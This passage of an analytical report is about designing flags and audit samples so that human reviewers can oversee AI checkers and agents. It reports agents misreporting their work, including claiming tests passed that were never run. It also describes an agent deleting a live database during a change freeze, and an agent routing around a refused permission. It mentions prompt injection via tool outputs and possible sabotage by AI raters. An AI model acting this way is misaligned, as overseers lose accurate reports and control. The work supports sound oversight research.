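Google had the opposite result with a similar feature. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* describes a pilot in which a language model highlighted keywords in posts from a live queue. The share of violations that raters caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their "violation" verdicts that were correct rose by 11 points. Review time didn't clearly change. Because both figures rose, the raters' judgement may have improved, rather than just their becoming more willing to say "violation".

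However, the pilot compared two weeks with highlights to the previous two weeks without them, and included only raters who had chosen to try the feature. These raters may have improved with practice, or the posts may have become easier to judge. Both studies found that pointing to specific words is useful, but they differ on whether it makes reviewers faster or more accurate.

### Scores and explanations for fraud analysts

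Online shops can use deferral to detect fraud, in which a model scores every purchase and analysts decide only those with inconclusive scores. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested what three professional analysts should see with these purchases. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six details that most raised or lowered the score.

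With the data alone, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 60 seconds per purchase. With the score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, since half of the purchases were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the method that produced them. These results are only weak evidence that scores reduce accuracy and that explanations partly restore it. The first two stages had only 200 purchases each, and the drop in accuracy between them was only marginally significant. The improvement with explanations could also be chance.

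Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same three analysts and reached a different conclusion. They used 500 purchases for each kind of message, kept fraud at its actual rate of about 15%, and let analysts pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they normally could. They also added explanations made of randomly chosen details or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The table gives d′, a measure of how well the analysts told fraud from legitimate purchases, calculated from the published rates.

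| What analysts saw | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases rejected | d′ | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 49% | 19% | 0.85 | 79 |
| Data and score | 49% | 12% | 1.16 | 51 |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 38–41% | 8–12% | 0.93–1.12 | 58–67 |
| Data, score and a random explanation | 39% | 10% | 0.99 | 56 |

The score made the analysts faster and raised their accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. They rejected fewer legitimate purchases but caught no more fraud. Accuracy is a poor measure here because someone who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the revenue lost to mistakes, counting missed fraud as more expensive than a wrongly rejected purchase. By that measure, the score made no clear difference.

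The explanations slowed the analysts down again without improving their decisions, and the real ones did no better than the random ones. But analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. A team that asked its reviewers whether explanations were useful could therefore easily get the wrong answer.

Both studies tested the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the speed gain attributed to the score. The explanations didn't help, probably because they pointed to details that were already on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that the model relied on the same signs of fraud as the analysts did.

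An explanation may be more useful if it contains something the reviewer would otherwise miss. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies this idea by training a language model to find signals that add to what decision-makers already know. For online conversations, the model produces a short label such as "promotes violence", an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

Another way to encourage people to assess an explanation independently is to remove the verdict from it, as *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) did. But an explanation can make the conclusion obvious without stating it. If the checker argues at length that an agent had no permission, leaving out "not permitted" will make little difference.

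### When a verdict is worth showing

Showing the verdict can be reasonable even if people rely on it too much. If the checker is much better than the reviewer, a reviewer who defers to it will be right more often. Across the whole fact-checking set, a rater who copied every AI verdict would have been about 12.6 percentage points more accurate than the average unaided rater.

We can work out roughly how good a checker has to be. Suppose that adding the verdict raises reviewers' accuracy by g points when the checker is right and lowers it by l points when the checker is wrong. If the checker is right in a share p of cases, adding the verdict raises average accuracy when

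$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy from 79.3% to 86% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 64% to about 45% when the AI was wrong. The gain, g, is therefore about 7 points and the loss, l, about 19, so the fuller message improves average accuracy only if the checker is right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was below that level on the 280 uncertain sentences but above it on the whole set. In the example of 10,000 cases, only 14% of flags are correct, so a message arguing that each flagged case is a problem would probably make reviewers less accurate. The threshold will differ elsewhere, because people may be more sceptical of a checker that is usually wrong.

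Speed can also justify showing a score. With a score, the fraud analysts needed 51 seconds per purchase instead of 79, so they could review about 54% more purchases. Their catch rate stayed the same, so they would catch about 50% more fraud per hour if enough purchases were waiting. For a team with a long backlog, this could be worth more than a small gain in accuracy per case.

But if the checker is accurate enough that people should nearly always defer to it, raising average accuracy is a poor reason to involve them. In the fact-checking study, people who rated every sentence with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that only wanted the highest average accuracy could have left most sentences to the AI and saved the raters' time.

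People are usually there to catch the checker's mistakes, so the organisation needs to know what happens to those. On the 280 sentences, the AI gave about 111 wrong verdicts and 169 right ones. The published rates imply the following results for an average rater:

| What the rater saw | Wrong AI verdicts corrected | Right AI verdicts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and quotations | 71 | 35 |
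| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 50 | 24 |

Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the quotations prevents 11 wrongful rejections of the AI's correct verdicts but leaves 21 more of its mistakes in place. This might still be worthwhile if a wrongful rejection did twice as much harm as an uncorrected mistake, but it would not be if the AI's mistakes included the most dangerous cases.

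In targeted review, the mistakes that reviewers can catch are mostly false flags. A reviewer who upheld every flag would add nothing, because the checker could block the same cases automatically. But if a second program filters or summarises the flags and describes a case as probably harmless, a reviewer who defers to that description could dismiss a real problem.

This matters most if an AI agent can mislead the checker. Suppose an agent falsely claims that the user approved a deletion, and the program that summarises the flag repeats the claim. The reviewer might notice the mistake if shown the user's actual words as well as the summary. Jain and colleagues also warn that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the review. A person who usually follows their verdicts would offer little protection against this.

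However, a team can't hide the verdict completely, because reviewers know that a flag means the checker found a possible problem. The fact-checking raters had no such hint, because the AI had low confidence in its verdicts on their sentences, and those verdicts could go either way. A team that reviews only flagged cases can leave out the reasoning and the score, or hold them back until the reviewer has made a first judgement, but its reviewers will still start out suspicious.

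For flags meant to catch serious mistakes, a sensible default is therefore to quote the relevant evidence, link to its source, and leave out the argument. The team can test this on past flags that it now knows were right or wrong, by showing some reviewers only the evidence and others the full message. The test should include enough wrong flags to measure results on them separately, because a checker that is right 95% of the time produces only five wrong flags in every hundred.

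## How much of the case to show, from whom and in what order

A flagged command can look harmful or harmless depending on how much of the record the reviewer sees with it. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer who saw only the deletion command might suspect sabotage. If the reviewer also sees the user's request, the command looks like exactly what the user asked for. The reviewer needs the list of jobs as well to see that the agent was guessing and that the job might belong to someone else.

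Showing reviewers the whole session would settle most such questions, but it would bring back the reading that targeted review was meant to avoid. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, which averaged about 460 transcript entries each. At five seconds per entry, a session of that length takes about 38 minutes to read. Reading the sessions behind the 575 flags in the 10,000-case example would take about 370 hours.

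Many people wouldn't read a long case in full. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully and 34% said they skim them. When an agent also displays its reasoning, 42% sometimes skip it or stop reading early because they are short of time, tired or given too much information.

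### An overview linked to the full record

One compromise is a short overview in which every item links to the relevant part of the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for its user.

Twelve people first used the normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

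For the main test, another 12 people each judged four answers with the normal display and four with a new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links from each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Accuracy was 73% with the normal display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the normal display.

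The new display saved time. Participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

With only 24 wrong answers per display, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand and deliberately copied the agent's mistakes into them. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. This may explain the extra confidence, and a checklist based on independent evidence might do better.

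An earlier round, also with 12 people, suggests that the content of an overview matters. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, but only 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the comparison is weak. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and an agent can follow reasonable steps but still read the wrong price.

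### Summaries in layers

Some problems don't appear in any single excerpt. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which earns money from fake clicks on advertisements. A reviewer has to look across many requests to tell them apart.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handled this when it let Claude operate computers. A language model summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred. It then summarises many of these summaries together, usually all those from one user, and cites representative interactions. A reviewer reads the combined summary first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample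 is a useful protection because a model can support almost any conclusion if it chooses all the examples.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

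These ratings don't measure how often reviewers reached the right decision from the summaries. About one summary in 50 left out too much, and omissions could be much more common where somebody was hiding a harmful step among ordinary ones. Reviewers also opened the originals only if the top summary looked bad, so they would have missed any harmful pattern that the model described as harmless. The team reports that the top summaries were highly reliable in practice but gives no figures.

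No experiment seems to have compared a plain excerpt, a linked overview and layered summaries on the same cases, so the choice is mostly a judgement about the kind of problem. An excerpt is probably enough for a command whose danger depends on one request. Reviewers need a link to the page with the prices to judge the aquarium mistake, and a summary of many interactions to judge a click farm.

### The agent's own account

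When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report, which is the easiest summary to show a reviewer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the software's automatic log of the agent's actions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

That sounds worse than it is, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. A report that truthfully said the agent had updated 12 files would get credit for only one of them. Reviewers also don't need to hear about every file the agent opened.

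False claims are more worrying. Of 99 claims that the researchers checked by hand, the log supported only 36. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another listed a new pull request (a proposed change to the code), but the agent had only looked at an existing test run. The 99 were claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the error rate across all claims is probably lower.

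The researchers also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This could mislead a reviewer exactly when something unexpected happened. However, part of this pattern results from how they measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log.

A person can believe an agent's false account of what it did. In the first Magentic-UI study, an agent ordering a pizza recorded that it had put three items in the basket. The browser showed two, but the participant trusted the agent's record.

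Anthropic has tested how much to show the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or the outputs of its tools, such as file contents and search results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision with its own framing. When the company also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

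This test used a language model, so it is only weak evidence about human reviewers. Anthropic gives no figures for these versions, and its set of real overreaching actions is small. It also added the agent's messages and the tool outputs at the same time, so we can't tell which of them made the results worse. Tool outputs can contain hidden instructions written to hijack an AI, which is a good reason to keep them from a classifier but a weaker reason to keep them from a person. A person judging the "cancel my job" case needs the list of jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that withholding tool outputs causes a similar problem for its classifier, which can't tell whether the agent found a job's identifier in a query or made it up.

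A sensible flag would therefore take its facts from the user's messages, the commands and the state of the system. It could still include the agent's explanation lower down, labelled as the agent's claim, since the agent may point to a permission that the excerpt left out. The reviewer can then look up that permission.

### Naming the claim to check

Even with a good excerpt, the reviewer has to work out what might be wrong with the case. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to narrow this down for peer review, in which scientists comment on each other's papers. The system flags comments that misstate what a paper says and shows the particular statement in each that the paper seems to refute.

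A language model rewrites a comment as up to six explicit statements, called premises, without reading the paper. A cheaper model then estimates how likely each premise is to be true, and the lowest estimate becomes the comment's score. In one example, a reviewer complained that other scientists couldn't reproduce a result because the authors had tested only Gopher, a model that wasn't publicly available. The paper's appendix contained results from a public model. The person checking this comment only needs to find out whether the authors tested anything besides Gopher.

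Song and colleagues simulated a policy in which the person overseeing the reviews reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. They used reviews of papers on language technology, where 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. With PremiseCheck's ranking, the three comments included an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one, compared with 29% when GPT-5.5 judged each comment as a whole. The two methods ranked the full set of comments about equally well (AUROC of 0.69 and 0.68), so PremiseCheck's advantage was among the few comments that a person would have time to read.

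This simulation involved no people. The 40% figure is based on the assumption that the reader recognises every error they come across, and it measures only which comments the system selects. No one has yet tested whether people judge a comment better when they see the premise. It seems plausible that they do, since Snapchat's moderators worked faster with specific words highlighted but not with a general description of the rule.

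Most of the flags would also be wrong. Errors were two to three times as common among the most suspicious 5% of comments as in the full set, which implies that roughly 10% to 14% of flags would be correct. The researchers traced 58% of a sample of false alarms from these reviews to the first step, where the language model had added to the comment, changed its direction or made it vaguer. Someone who saw only the premise could refute a claim that nobody had made, so the original comment should appear beside the premise.

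For the agent that tried to delete branches from a shared server, the reviewer would need to check whether the user had authorised deletions there. This is harder than checking a comment about a paper, which a single sentence in the paper can contradict. No quotation can show that a permission is missing, so the reviewer has to confirm that none of the user's messages grants it. The flag should therefore link to all of those messages, which are usually a small part of the transcript.

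### Judging before seeing the verdict

Reviewers can also be shown a flag's information in stages. This can be a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people's quick, intuitive response so that they think about a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" do this. With AI advice, cognitive forcing usually means having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's.

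In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of showing people an AI's suggestions. They gave 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

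| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it. People with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain from when it was wrong. On these figures, forcing raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. In most queues of flags for rare problems, well over a fifth of the flags are wrong, although reviewers may already be sceptical of a checker that is usually wrong.

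The three forcing methods didn't clearly differ, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a button or a delay. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the versions that most reduce over-reliance often frustrate people.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. They failed especially among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking.

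In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without an AI's recommendation. When they saw the recommendation, they gave it almost as much weight as their own independent judgement. This is reasonable if the two are about equally good, but the experts did it even when it made their estimates worse. The recommendation influenced them more under time pressure.

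Judging first may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pools studies of radiologists looking for small growths in lung scans. Reading the scan first and then checking the software's marks added about 78 seconds per case, while showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. If judging first added 78 seconds to each of the 575 flags in the example, it would use more than 12 of the team's 100 hours.

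Ghanem argues, for a different reason, that reviewers should judge a case before they see the machine's verdict. A reviewer who reads the machine's conclusion first tends to adopt its assumptions, so the two are more likely to make the same mistakes. The flag already makes reviewers suspicious, but the team can withhold the rule and the score until reviewers have answered a simple question, such as whether the user authorised the action. Given the extra work and the mixed results, this is probably worth doing only for flags where a mistake would be serious.

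### A poor flag and a better one

Anthropic's log says little about the agent that was asked to "clean up old branches", so the details below are invented. A poor flag might read:

> High risk (94%). The agent is attempting a destructive operation that exceeds its authority. Allow or deny?

The reviewer learns the checker's opinion and almost nothing about the case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who answer a bare "allow this action?" can't see what authority they are lending to the agent. A better flag would look like this:

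| Field | What the reviewer sees | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "Clean up old branches." A search found no other message about branches or the server. (Link to all the user's messages.) | Some evidence |
| The exact action | Delete 14 branches from the shared server. (Link to the command and the 14 names.) | Argument and survey answers |
| What it affects | Nine branches are already part of the main code. Five contain work that exists nowhere else on the server, three of them by colleagues. | Design judgement |
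| Can it be undone? | The nine lose no work. The five are recoverable only if someone has a copy. The system found no backup. | Design judgement |
| The rule triggered | Deleting shared work that the user didn't name. | Weak, indirect evidence |
| Evidence against the alarm | The user did ask for a clean-up, and nobody has changed any of the 14 branches for 90 days. | Design judgement, with mixed evidence |
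| Choices | Allow all 14; allow only the nine; refuse this command; forbid all deletions on the server during this task; ask the user. | Requests from users |

The evidence is strongest for showing reviewers the user's words. Anthropic's classifier blocked actions the user had requested when it couldn't see those words. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and a reviewer can't judge the fit without knowing what the user asked for.

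The main argument for showing reviewers the exact action is that approving a plan can't catch a mistake in a command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also makes this argument. Here, "delete old branches" would fairly describe the plan whether the agent deleted them from the user's computer or from the server. About a third of survey respondents said they check which file a request names, and a quarter said they look at the command or title.

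Salerno and colleagues recommend telling people whether an action can be undone, because practitioners already take this into account. Nobody seems to have tested whether this information improves decisions. It should come from a check of the system rather than from the agent. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent treated the deletion as irreversible, but the data could be recovered from a snapshot. An agent could just as easily make the opposite mistake and describe a permanent loss as temporary.

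The rule identifies the claim to check, as a premise does in PremiseCheck, but it also suggests the verdict. It should be short and specific, and it is the field to withhold if the team wants reviewers to make a first judgement without that hint. Reviewers also see evidence against the alarm because most flags in a typical queue are wrong. This field contains a few facts and no argument, because two long opposing arguments didn't help the fact-checkers in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

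Four of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. Some products already allow this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon system that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs.

A reviewer can also refuse one command without forbidding other ways to do the same thing. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. An agent that is refused permission to delete branches with one command might try another, so the flag includes a separate option to forbid all deletions on the server.

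This flag would take perhaps a minute to read, which is reasonable for a few hundred flags but not for every permission prompt in a working day. The reviewer can then let the agent remove the nine finished branches and ask the user about the other five. With only "allow" and "deny", the reviewer would have to either risk losing colleagues' work or refuse a clean-up the user asked for.

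## Finding what the checker missed

Good flags help reviewers only with flagged cases. In the 10,000-case example, 20 of the 100 problems are among the 9,425 cases that nobody opens. The fourth premise of the argument for targeting is that the loss from these missed problems is smaller than the gain among flagged cases, and that a team can measure the loss. A team can't measure it from the review records, so someone has to look at unflagged cases.

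### Labels only where the checker looked

A team that reviews only flagged items can't use those reviews to measure its checker's sensitivity, which is the share of all problems that the checker flags. Every problem the team knows about is one the checker flagged, so dividing flagged problems by known problems always gives 100%, whether the checker caught 5 of every 100 problems or 95.

In medicine, this is an extreme form of verification bias. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, the first test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of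 those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the scan's true sensitivity is 57%.

This correction is fragile because it depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%. With none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. They calculate that one missed patient would have reduced it to 70%.

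The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial shows how much doctors can find by checking people a test didn't flag. Doctors normally used the level of PSA, a protein in the blood, to decide which men needed a biopsy, but the trial also took biopsies from men with low levels. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, about 15% of men with a normal physical examination and a PSA below the traditional threshold may have had cancer. Many prostate cancers never cause harm, so not all of these were serious misses, but ordinary screening records would have contained hardly any of these cancers.

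The same gap causes trouble when a model learns from past decisions. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses the example of a child-protection hotline, where staff find out whether a child was at risk only if they investigate the call. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with this problem, including content moderation and financial auditing.

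Suppose the team retrains its checker on its reviewers' verdicts. If the team counts every unflagged case as harmless, it trains the checker to treat the 20 missed problems as acceptable behaviour. If the team leaves the unflagged cases out, the checker gets better at telling flagged cases apart but learns nothing about the problems it missed. Its precision could then improve every month while it kept missing the same kinds of problem.

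Statisticians often correct for unrepresentative data by giving extra weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the unlabelled ones. This can't work for a kind of problem the checker never flags, because there are no labelled examples to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also warn that standard corrections often fail here. They suggest filling in some missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, but this would reinforce any blind spot that all the experts share.

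### Random misses and shared misses

Some misses are random. If a checker has an independent 20% chance of missing each occurrence of a problem, it has only a 0.8% chance of missing a problem that occurs three times. But if the checker can't detect that kind of problem at all, it will miss all three occurrences, and running it again won't help.

Misses of the second kind are a particular worry when the checker and the agent come from the same family of models. A mistake that a model tends to make may also look normal to a checker built on that model. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio:

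$$\rho = \frac{\text{checker's miss rate on the agent's own flaws}}{\text{checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the checker fail independently. If a checker misses 20% of the flaws that people planted but 40% of the agent's own, the ratio is 2. A test with planted flaws would then put the checker's sensitivity at 80%, but its sensitivity in use would be 60%.

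Ghanem cites evidence that language models favour their own output when they judge it, and a study by Goel and colleagues in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Buying the checker from another company may help only partly, since companies train their models on much of the same public data. Ghanem hypothesises that AI systems that write, defend and test software all fail on the same cases, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

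People can miss the same problems that an automated checker misses. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through.

### How a missing mark affects the reader

When a checker marks possible problems but people still read every case, the checker can also make them more likely to miss a problem in what they read.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 professional readers examined mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The readers could see marks from a computer aid they had used in an earlier trial. The researchers chose cases on which the aid did badly. Of the 30 mammograms with cancer, the aid marked the cancer correctly on ten, marked only the wrong places on 11 and put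 no marks on nine. The readers found so few cancers that the researchers then gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the aid.

| What the aid had done | Cancers recalled by readers with the aid | Cancers recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the aid and 54% when they did not.

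The readers were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. But the group with the aid included twice as many radiologists, so a lack of qualifications is an unlikely explanation. The test was also unusually harsh, because the aid missed two-thirds of the cancers when the readers' previous experience would have led them to expect it to miss about a third. Some readers didn't notice this, and five of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards said the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

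Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers either searched unmarked mammograms less carefully or saw something odd and took the lack of a mark as reassurance. The published rates fit the second explanation slightly better. Readers with the aid made mistakes on 6% of healthy mammograms without marks, compared with 12% for readers without the aid. With the invisible cancers excluded, their d′ on unmarked cases was about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for readers without the aid, but their criterion was stricter by almost half a standard deviation, so most of the change was in how much evidence they required. Requiring more evidence on unmarked cases is sensible when an aid rarely misses anything, but it was harmful here because the aid had missed so much.

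To avoid comparing different readers, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had the same five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times. In three of the sessions, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". For the four cancers it wrongly labelled "normal", the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results. The increase is large, but it comes from five radiologists and four X-rays, and the session without AI always came first.

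Telling reviewers that a case is normal may do more harm than leaving it unmarked. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people without medical training look for cancers that the researchers had added to mammograms. Some participants saw a message only when the computer suspected cancer, while others saw one with every mammogram, including "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely". Those who saw a message every time missed more cancers overall, and the gap between their miss rates on unflagged and flagged cancers was larger. The experiment had no group without computer help, so it can't show whether a missing message is itself harmful, but it gives some reason to leave unflagged cases blank instead of labelling them safe.

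Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which a supposed AI suggested wrong categories for mammograms. The share that readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. However, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI as if it came from a person. Readers seem to have been more sceptical of the AI than of a colleague.

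In targeted review, this effect could make reviewers less likely to catch what the checker missed. Reviewers who know the checker has cleared a case will probably demand more evidence before calling it a problem. A team can avoid this by mixing cleared cases with flagged ones and hiding the flags until the reviewer has made a first judgement.

### What a random sample can show

The most direct way to estimate what the checker misses is an audit sample, in which people read randomly chosen unflagged cases. Suppose the team reads 300 of the 9,425. The chance that they contain none of the 20 problems is about

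$$\left(1 - \frac{20}{9{,}425}\right)^{300} \approx 0.53$$

Each problem in the sample stands for about 31 in the whole unflagged set, so the estimate depends heavily on luck:

| Problems in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated problems missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 31 | 72% |
| 2 | 11% | 63 | 56% |
| 3 or more | 3% | 94 or more | 46% or less |

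The checker's true sensitivity is 80%, and none of the possible results gives that figure.

A sample without problems still provides an upper limit on the rate of missed problems. By the rule of three, if n random cases contain no problems, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, or 94 missed problems. So even if reviewers had confirmed all 80 flagged problems, the checker's sensitivity could be as low as 46% (80 out of 174). It could be slightly lower if the people reading the sample overlooked something.

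By the same formula, reviewers would need to read about 1,410 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed problem. The exact number is nearer 1,310, because nobody reads the same case twice. At ten minutes each, 1,410 cases would take 235 hours.

Reviewing even the 300 cases would take 50 of the team's 100 hours. On the invented curve for how quickly reviewers find problems, halving the time for flagged cases reduces the problems caught from 70 to 55. The team would miss 15 problems it would otherwise have caught, and the sample would contain 0.6 problems on average.

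If a similar queue arrives every week, the team could audit 30 cases a week instead. It would give up less than one caught problem a week and would have audited 300 cases after ten weeks. But the result would be an average over the ten weeks, so a blind spot that appeared in week nine would probably not show up.

Choosing between targeted and blanket review requires much less precision than estimating sensitivity. In 100 hours, blanket review catches about 13% of all problems, however many there are, while targeted review catches 70 problems. Blanket review would match that only if there were about 530 problems in total, 450 of them unflagged. That would mean nearly 5% of unflagged cases had problems. Reviewers can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence if they read a sample of about 60 unflagged cases, which takes ten hours, and find no problems.

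With 1,000 hours, the decision is much closer. If the checker misses 20 problems, targeted review catches 76 and blanket review 74. If it misses 94, targeted review still catches 76, but blanket review catches 128. A clean sample of 300 is consistent with either number of missed problems. So the fourth premise is fairly easy to test when reviewers have very little time per case, but hard when they have enough for blanket review to be a serious alternative. In both calculations, every problem counts as equally serious and equally easy for people to spot.

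### Sampling the more suspicious cases

Reviewers working through a random sample spend most of their time on obviously harmless cases. If the checker scores each case, the team can sample more heavily from those that came close to being flagged.

Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed problems are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases. The team reads 200 of those and 100 of the other 8,425. It now has about a 95% chance of finding at least one problem, compared with 47% for a simple random sample of the same size. To estimate the total, it has to weight each problem it finds by the number of cases that problem stands for:

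$$\text{estimated problems missed} = \sum \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Here π_i is the probability that problem i was sampled. Each sampled problem from the high-scoring group counts as 5 problems, and each one from the low-scoring group counts as about 84.

The disadvantage is that the team learns less about the low-scoring cases, where a blind spot would be. If the 100 cases sampled from that group contain no problems, the group could still contain up to about 250, by the rule of three. With the simple random sample, the upper limit was only 94 for the whole unflagged set.

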